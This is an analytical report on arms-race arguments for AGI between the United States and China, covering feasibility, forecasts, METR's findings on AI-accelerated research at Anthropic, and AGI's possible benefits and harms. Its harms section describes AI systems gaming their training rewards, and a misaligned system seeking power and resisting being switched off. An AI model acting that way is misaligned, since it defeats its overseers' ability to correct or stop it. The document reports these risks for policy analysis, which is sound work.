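# What is known and not known about AGI's feasibility, its benefits and a rival's AGI programme, and what this means for arms-race arguments

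## What does the argument for racing to AGI assume?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at most cognitive work, such as research, programming, planning and writing. Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every cognitive field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Some researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because AI systems that could do AI research would help to build better systems, which would do the research better still. This cycle might lead to an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress.

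According to the racing argument, a state should speed up its AI development to reach AGI before a rival, and put safety second where the two conflict. Its advocates nearly always mean that the United States should race China. They expect the winner to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

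American politicians and executives had talked of an "AI race" with China for years, though it was often unclear whether they meant anything beyond economic competition. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, says the stronger claim, that the race is about more than economic competition, took hold in 2024. He attributes this mainly to two essays, one by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of its competitor OpenAI.

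### The argument in use

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay. By AGI he means AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level, as the security site Lawfare explains. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the main steps of his argument. He finds AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects superintelligence soon afterwards, about a year later according to a *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Within years, militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents, because better sensors and thousands of interceptors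 built in robot factories could stop a retaliatory strike. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of only months could be enough to gain this advantage.

Aschenbrenner argues that China can compete on computing power and algorithms, and can also steal American breakthroughs. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) quotes his warning that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He fears that if China then reached superintelligence first, the result would be a totalitarian world order that nobody could dislodge.

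Shorter versions of the case tend to drop two of Aschenbrenner's qualifications. He writes about what China could do "if and when" the Party mobilises for AGI, not about a mobilisation already under way. He also calls the control of systems much smarter than humans an unsolved problem, and he wants a healthy lead partly because he thinks safety depends on one. Once the United States was clearly winning, he would have it offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against the spread of the technology. This is the most careful version of the racing argument, and rebutting a cruder one does not rebut it. His forecasts have a mixed record so far. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in the outcome, through an investment fund that Aalborg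 University puts at more than $1.5 billion.

The argument reached Congress five months after the essay. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it each year on how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, modelled on the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission wants multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wants the secretary of defense to give AI goods a "DX Rating", which puts orders at the front of suppliers' queues. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, argued to Reuters that, historically, countries that move first in a period of rapid technological change can shift the balance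 of power. The Reuters article, Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), notes that the Commission offered no specific investment strategy.

The Commission supplied little evidence about China. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), called its evidence "threadbare". According to Mateusz, Lovely found no source in the report for the claim that the Chinese government means to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The commissioners received classified briefings and may put what they learn there into a classified annex, so the public text may not contain everything they knew. But the chairman and vice chair do not mention AI among the briefing topics in their covering letter, which range from European views of China to Hong Kong and Taiwan.

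The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) uses stronger racing language but has much less to do with AGI. It says that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. It proposes to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres, export American AI to allies and tighten controls on chip exports to adversaries. It does not use the words AGI or superintelligence. It argues that slow adoption in large organisations holds the country back more than any shortage of models does. It also proposes research on how to interpret and control AI systems, which it says would make them more useful for defence. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council objected that nobody can say when the United States has won the race, because the government has not named the destination.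 The goal was still as vague in September 2026, when President Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

### Four assumptions and three questions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct what a person has to believe for racing to make sense. They are opponents of racing, but their reconstruction is a fair one, and they grant most of it for the sake of argument before they attack it. In their definition, a state races when the aim of reaching AGI before others is what mainly drives its decisions about frontier AI. Such a state avoids anything that might slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its competitors'. They find four assumptions behind this policy:

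1. Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
2. An actor that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing to AGI already, or is likely to.

The case for urgency depends on all of these assumptions. If AGI is many decades off, hurrying for a few years now gains little. If AGI gives no decisive advantage, the loser can catch up, and there is no finish line to reach first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that, for this reason, nobody runs a GDP race. They cite the Action Plan as an example of a race, but it fits their definition badly by this standard, because having "the largest AI ecosystem" is much more like having the largest GDP than like crossing a finish line. If a state would be just as safe and prosperous whoever came first, it has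 no reason to make sacrifices for the lead. And if no rival is racing, the leader can slow down without being overtaken.

The argument also assumes that "AGI" means the same thing throughout. Aschenbrenner uses the term for AI that does knowledge work at or above the human level. The Commission uses it for AI that surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence. AI will meet a less demanding definition sooner, but there is also less reason to think that meeting it brings world domination. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think AGI is already here. If they are right, AGI in their sense has so far made no state dominant. An argument does not establish its conclusion if it uses a less demanding definition to predict when AGI will arrive and a more demanding one to predict what the winner will gain.

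Even if their terms keep the same meaning throughout, the four assumptions are not quite enough to establish the conclusion. Mateusz identifies a further claim, that racing is still America's best option after its rivals react. China might start a symmetric project, for instance, or try to sabotage the American one. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect the winner to dominate also expect it to keep control of what it has built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge both claims. They provisionally accept all four assumptions and still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too.

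The same two authors set out the advocates' answers. AGI that did as its users intended could cure diseases and raise incomes, so every year of delay would postpone those benefits. Safety research may also depend on progress at the frontier, since researchers need powerful systems to study and could use them as assistants. On that view, a slowdown would delay safety research too.

The four assumptions raise three disputed questions, each of which calls for a different sort of evidence. The first is feasibility, meaning whether anyone can build AGI and how soon. The second is desirability, which covers whether AGI would give its holder a decisive advantage and how much it matters who that holder is. The third is whether a rival has an AGI programme, meaning an organised effort to build AGI. A company may have such a programme even if its government does not, but the racing argument requires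 a rival that could turn AGI into national power.

The claim that AGI is feasible is partly a forecast. Anyone can observe what AI systems do now and how fast they have improved, but predicting AGI within some number of years means extrapolating from those observations. A forecast of AGI by 2027 will prove right or wrong, though a missed date would show only that AGI was not feasible that soon.

The assumption that winning the race is desirable depends on both facts and values. Whether a lead in AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent is a factual question, though a very uncertain one that military analysts dispute. Whether American dominance would be good, and for whom, is a question of values, and people who agree on every fact about AGI could still disagree about it. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two versions of the claim. In the self-interested version, a state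 should race because winning is better for that state. In the moral version, it should race because its winning is better for the world. The moral version needs more support, such as a reason to think that a liberal democracy would be less likely to abuse its dominance.

Whether a rival has an AGI programme is mostly a question about the present. Some officials in Beijing know whether their government has made AGI a goal, so finding out requires access rather than forecasting. But a government has reasons to hide such a programme, and sometimes reasons to exaggerate one. The Action Plan directs American agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The second half of the fourth assumption is that a rival is *likely* to race, and intelligence cannot reveal a decision that nobody has made yet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no AGI race was under way.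 In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which leaves open whether it will later.

### How the assumptions combine

Someone may find each assumption plausible and still be unsure what to think of them together. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.7 to AGI being feasible soon, 0.5 to its giving a decisive advantage, and 0.3 to a rival's racing. The figures are purely illustrative. If the three are independent, so that learning about one says nothing about the others, the analyst can multiply:

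0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

That is roughly one chance in ten that all three hold, although no single figure was lower than 0.3.

Independence is a poor assumption here, though. A government is likelier to race for something that looks within reach. Say that the probability of a rival's racing is 0.6 if AGI is feasible soon. Then the product is:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21

The chance has doubled. The analyst also has to give up 0.3 as the overall chance that a rival races, because a 0.6 chance if AGI is feasible makes the overall chance at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The 0.3 may have come from watching what the rival does today, while AGI still looks remote to its leaders.

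Other links between the assumptions could raise or lower the product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an intelligence explosion would support both feasibility and decisive advantage, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring AGI sooner and also widen the winner's lead. If that link raised the middle figure from 0.5 to 0.7, the product would be about 0.29. But a decisive advantage may require a long lead, and a rival that is racing hard is less likely to be far behind, which would lower the product.

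Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state which races gives its opponent a reason to race as well. The probability that a rival will race therefore depends partly on what the state itself does. If an American crash programme, a centrally directed state project to reach AGI as fast as possible, raised that probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the programme itself would have doubled the probability of the assumption used to justify it, that the rival will race.

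The importance of who holds the advantage enters this calculation as the size of the loss if the wrong side wins, not as another factor in the product, so a low product does not refute the racing argument. Governments prepare for invasions and epidemics that they consider much less likely than one in ten. Suppose that a state would lose 100 units of whatever it values if a rival won, that this loss is certain if all three assumptions hold and the state does nothing, and that racing would halve the chance of it. Racing would then reduce the expected loss by about 5 units if the product is 0.105, and by about 10 if it is 0.21. An advocate can fairly say that this is a lot to give up for caution. But the same arithmetic applies to the dangers of haste. If racing added five percentage points to the chance of an equally large catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, it would add 5 units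 of expected loss, which would cancel nearly all of the gain at the lower product.

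## Can AGI be built, and how soon?

Someone who says that AGI is feasible may mean that nothing in nature rules it out, that today's methods will lead to it, that it will arrive by a certain date, or that it is already here. These claims need different evidence. The human brain is a good reason to think that general intelligence is possible, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive. The argument for racing depends on AGI arriving fairly soon, so it gets the least support from the best-supported claim, that nothing in nature rules AGI out.

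### Is AGI possible in principle?

The brain is a physical object that uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, and it does every kind of cognitive work in the definition of AGI. If physical processes in the brain can produce general intelligence, it is hard to see why no other physical process could. Opponents can answer that the brain does something no computer can imitate, or that a suitable program exists but nobody could find it in a practical amount of time.

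*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists five works on the controversy over AGI's feasibility. In one of them, the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland (2020) argues that people know a great deal that they cannot put into words, and that they learn it by having bodies and growing up in a society. A computer does neither, so he thinks it will never have such knowledge. He may be right about what a computer can understand, but most people in this debate define AGI by the work it can do, which tests can measure. A machine might do that work without the knowledge, or pick up enough of it from written records of people using it.

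Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue mathematically that the search for a program that behaves like a person is hopeless. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. She has to find a program, within some size limit, whose responses to situations match a person's noticeably more often than chance. They prove that a fast general method for this task would also give a fast method for NP-hard problems, which computer scientists believe have none. If that belief is right, the resources she needs grow so steeply with the complexity of the situations that no realistic computer could supply them. Van Rooij and colleagues do not deny that thinking is a kind of computation, so the fact that brains produce human behaviour does not refute their argument, which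 is about how hard it is to find such a program.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. A task can be hard in this sense because there are some possible sets of examples on which every fast method fails. Human behaviour may not be such a set, since it has a lot of structure for a learner to exploit. Human intelligence also evolved with finite resources, though it took hundreds of millions of years. And "noticeably more often than chance" is a low standard, which language models seem to meet for much of what people write. Van Rooij and colleagues regard such systems as decoys that only look human-like. Even if they are right, a machine that designed weapons and wrote software in unhuman ways would be enough for the racing argument.

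### Is AGI already here?

In a comment for *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues cite, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their case depends on what it is reasonable to require of a machine. They argue that it need not be competent in every field, since no person is. Nor does it have to be infallible, think as people do or surpass the best humans.

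The main objection is that the systems' abilities are uneven. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe, describes a "jagged frontier" in which models earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad while a comparable model could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Models do best where data are clean and plentiful, and worst where a job takes common sense, tacit knowledge or long planning. The study's examples date from 2025, and models have improved a lot since, but in September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, was AGI.

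Astra's results on a test called ARC-AGI-3 show how hard it is to settle such a dispute with a score. The test consists of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about half of one per cent. On 3 September the Foundation published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were for the same model, but with a different harness, the software that passes the model its task and manages its memory. The lower score comes from a standard harness that the Foundation uses for every developer's models, and the higher one from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, but the higher one is more relevant to what a company can build, since a company can use whatever software works best with its model. The Foundation said it was not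 claiming that Astra was AGI.

Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Chen and colleagues compare AI with an individual, while many of their critics compare it with everything a capable workforce can do collectively. Evidence could still weaken either side's case. If the best systems kept failing at many ordinary mental tasks that most adults can do, that would count against Chen and colleagues. The sceptics' case would be weaker if employers handed whole jobs to AI, including the incidental tasks, and did not need to take them back.

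### Will present methods get there?

Developers now train large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, then train them further by trial and error, mostly on tasks whose results a computer can check. Nobody has a theory that predicts how capable this training can make a system, so the case that it will lead to AGI rests mainly on extrapolation.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary test, and the harder test that follows uses a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR got round this by putting tasks from several tests on one scale, the time a human expert needs for each. The tasks take from a second to a full working day or more. A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which METR estimates that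 it succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR later found broadly similar rates on nine other benchmarks, in fields from mathematics to self-driving, according to its *Featured Research*.

Progress has probably sped up since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) compares several curves by how well each predicts data that were not used to fit it. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

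How soon models reach a horizon of one working year depends heavily on that rate. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from a horizon of 16 hours. Those doublings would take a little over two years at four months each, or about four years at seven months each.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. In spring 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Understanding AI points out that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already solved some of the hardest ones, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the set contained only 19 software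 tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for new tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days.

A 50% success rate is also a generous standard. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments, though a company that can check results cheaply may be happy to run a model several times and use the best attempt. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd noted in spring 2026 that the 80% horizon was on or slightly below its old trend, while the 50% horizon seemed to leap ahead.

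The most serious doubt is about the kind of task METR uses. Understanding AI notes that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, and much human work is none of these. Developers can also train a model by trial and error most easily on such tasks, so progress on them may be faster than on others. METR's testing also has a bias that understates progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that METR does not test Claude Code or Codex, the tools through which programmers use these models, and argues that much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from such tools.

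If horizons stopped growing while developers kept adding computing power and data, that would be strong evidence against present methods. So would a widening gap between test scores and performance in open-ended work. Horizons have not stopped growing. The gap is much harder to measure, so sceptics and enthusiasts can both read the same charts as support for their view of it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

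In an intelligence explosion, progress would outpace even the steepest of these trend lines. For that to happen, AI has to speed up AI research enough that each generation of models takes less time to develop than the one before. Suppose that one generation takes 12 months, that each generation doubles the speed of research, and that developers find the easy improvements first, so each generation takes more research than the last. If it takes 1.5 times as much, the next three generations take 9 months, about 7 and about 5, and the intervals keep shrinking until something else, such as the supply of chips, limits progress. If it takes three times as much, the next two generations take 18 months and 27, so progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more.

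David Thorstad expects something like the second case. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), he argues that good ideas become harder to find and that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest. Experiments, for example, need computing time however fast the researchers think. Rendall and colleagues count these among what may be the strongest arguments against an explosion. But more than half of the participants in a 2023 survey of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks, though they were judging a situation nobody has seen.

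The most direct evidence about the present is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

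The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause this. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up.

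METR admits that the number is fragile. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that both would exaggerate the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate also depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged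 pace.

Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to take out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable excuse, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR says that it took no payment, and it has been willing to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

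The companies' own figures are larger but less reliable. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter its developers produced eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, though Anthropic admitted that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but its own models helped to make the ratings. Employees who answered informal polls in October thought that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR calls these polls very weak evidence. If the company's overall gain was twofold, the gap is probably both because the employees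 are badly mistaken about their own gains and because their speed was not what held the company back.

Its caution is justified, because people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown can't be assumed to hold for the tools of late 2026. METR's February 2026 progress report had newer data suggesting that AI now speeds developers up, although the trial method had become unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. People probably still misjudge their own speed, however. METR told The Decoder that an experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would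 be extremely informative, but it is hard to organise.

AI is very probably speeding up AI research at one leading company. Whether this will set off an explosion depends on whether help from the next models grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvements. A single doubling cannot settle this, because it is consistent with both the first year of an explosion and a one-off gain after which progress continues at the new speed. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it is not confident of the result. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI mostly assists their research and does not yet carry it out alone, though there were signs that this would change soon.

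An explosion in AI research would not transform an economy or an army at the same speed. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's estimate that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. They also cite the objection that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and adoption.

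### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts of AGI's arrival differ by decades, and forecasters are often predicting different things. In 2023, for example, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The two groups' answers were 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

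The forecasting website Metaculus shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Its forecasters predict when a "weakly general" system will arrive, which must pass a fairly easy imitation game, do well in a school mathematics exam and master an old video game, among other things. They separately predict the arrival of a "general" system, which must also withstand two hours of hostile questioning by experts and assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, sets a harder test, in which AI must outdo professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

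| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | 2023 | Machines beat people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outdoes 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
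| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | 2023 | Machines could fully take over every occupation | 2116 |

The Institute's experts were more cautious than their median date of 2050 suggests, because that date applies only "if before 2100". They gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which implies a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050.

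Differing definitions can't explain all of the spread in forecasts. Negele and colleagues use an undemanding definition of AGI, AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and at the end of 2025 they thought it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier. People who expect an intelligence explosion will put all of these milestones close together, while people who expect bottlenecks will spread them over decades. This disagreement is factual, which explains why a single company's report could change some people's forecasts so much.

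Mowshowitz wrote that after METR's November report, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said in public lectures that month that capabilities were likely to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI began to automate AI research. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's forecast extrapolates far beyond a few months of self-reported data, and the last tasks to automate may well be the hardest. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

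### How good have the forecasters been?

Most experts have underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve. When AI Impacts asked researchers its question about tasks in 2022, the date by which they gave even odds was 2060. A year later it was 2047, 13 years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. People who follow the field for a living have made the same mistake. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

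Experts have sometimes overestimated what those capabilities would do in practice. Before METR's 2025 trial, economists predicted that AI would cut the programmers' working time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, but the programmers took longer with AI. Predictions about AGI can concern either test scores or practical effects, so a forecaster who has learnt to expect higher test scores than the median expert does should not automatically bring forward the date at which AI can do everybody's job.

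Governments have had to revise their views too. Negele and colleagues quote Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". Such revisions can go too far. Mowshowitz takes the danger of an explosion in 2027 very seriously, but thinks that many people changed their forecasts too much after METR's report. He warns them to be ready for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal, and not to treat that outcome as proof that the worry was foolish, because events arrive later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median date half the time. Likewise, if AGI does come in 2028, that will not show that somebody who gave it a 20% chance was wrong.

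### What can a government rely on?

A government can now safely assume that AI systems can do some well-specified software jobs that take skilled people hours or days, that progress has not plateaued so far, and that AI gives real help with AI research in at least one leading laboratory. It has no good reason to rule AGI out as impossible, and would be unwise to dismiss the possibility of AGI, on the less demanding definitions, within ten years.

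Any date for AGI, including 2027, is still a forecast. So are the claims that present methods will handle open-ended work as well as they handle tests, and that there will be an intelligence explosion. A minister who hears that "AGI is coming by 2030" should ask what the speaker means by AGI and how probable the speaker thinks it is. A 50% chance of a system that passes Metaculus's easier tests is a reason to prepare for disruption, but a much weaker reason for a crash programme.

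## Would AGI be beneficial, and would being first secure the benefit?

People who say that AGI is worth having may mean that it would be good for the world, that it would be good for a particular group (such as Americans or the owners of AI companies), or that the first state to build it would gain a lasting advantage. The argument for racing depends mainly on the third claim, but its advocates often make all three together, so the hope of curing cancer can seem like a reason to race China.

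### How AGI could do good

A company that has trained a capable model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. If the model can do the work of a good scientist, the company gets the equivalent of thousands of scientists without spending twenty years educating each one. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He doesn't expect it to take weeks, because cell experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the researchers are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list similar hopes, including rapid growth, slower ageing and better collective decisions.

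William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also consider how such fast progress would affect politics. Rendall and colleagues draw on their work to suggest that abundance could remove a common reason for states to fight. AGI might also help inspectors monitor arms control agreements and help states make binding promises to each other.

These hopes are not equally well supported. The evidence is strongest for science, where narrow AI has already made great advances on problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon explains why other benefits may come more slowly. The solution to a computational problem can lead almost immediately to a new drug. But a better way to run an army or an economy works only if large numbers of people change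 what they do, and those people have conflicting interests and know things they do not share. AGI also cannot discover the best health service for a country, because people disagree about how to distribute the benefits and costs. The hope for peace has the weakest support. Scholars since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and AGI could make growth much more uneven.

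In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that people could have most of the benefits without AGI. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system, so he wants "Tool AI" that never combines all three. The protein research gives his view some support. But a system that planned a research programme, ran the laboratory and changed course when an experiment failed would be close to having all three, and Amodei's predictions depend on systems of this kind. Postponing AGI would lose little of the benefit if most of it comes from narrow tools that people direct, but may lose a great deal if it comes from AI that works without people.

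### How AGI could do harm

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event a catastrophe if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They think AGI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and that methods for preventing one of these ways would often do nothing to prevent the others.

The danger that gets most attention is loss of control. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour, but the reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Training also rewards what a system does without revealing why. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, notes that developers are getting better at building systems that know what people want, but that building systems that care about it is harder. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a powerful system with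 the wrong goal might seek power and resist being switched off. This argument depends on the assumption that future systems will pursue goals persistently. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

People could also use an obedient AGI to do terrible things. Brundage worries that a model merely good enough to design a new pathogen would become widely available before the world had safeguards against it. As evidence, he said in 2025 that leading AI companies had begun to see their models lower the barriers to such attacks, though the trend had not gone far. More is known about how a disease can spread than about how much AI would help somebody make one.

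A government or company with AGI might need far fewer people to carry out its orders. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in a coup, and their refusal has often made coups fail. Fearon cites a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on the danger that a head of state or the leader of an AI project could build an AI workforce loyal to one person, perhaps with armies of robots and drones. This is an extrapolation from how power works now. It doesn't require AI to have goals of its own, only that somebody uses AI to replace the people who could have refused.

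Humans could also lose their influence gradually, even if every system did as its user asked. If AI managed companies slightly better than people do, companies that kept their human managers would lose business to those that didn't, so owners would replace them one by one. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, fear that the same pressure in many parts of society could eventually leave people with little influence over what happens. People already delegate a lot of work to AI, but this doesn't show that they couldn't take it back.

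Several small dangers can add up to a large one. If four catastrophes are independent and each has a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

That is more than 18%. The figures are illustrative, and the risks may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI reliably obeys its owners, takeover by AI becomes less likely but misuse by the owners more likely. The total would be 20% if no two of the four risks could happen together, and 5% if all four always happened together.

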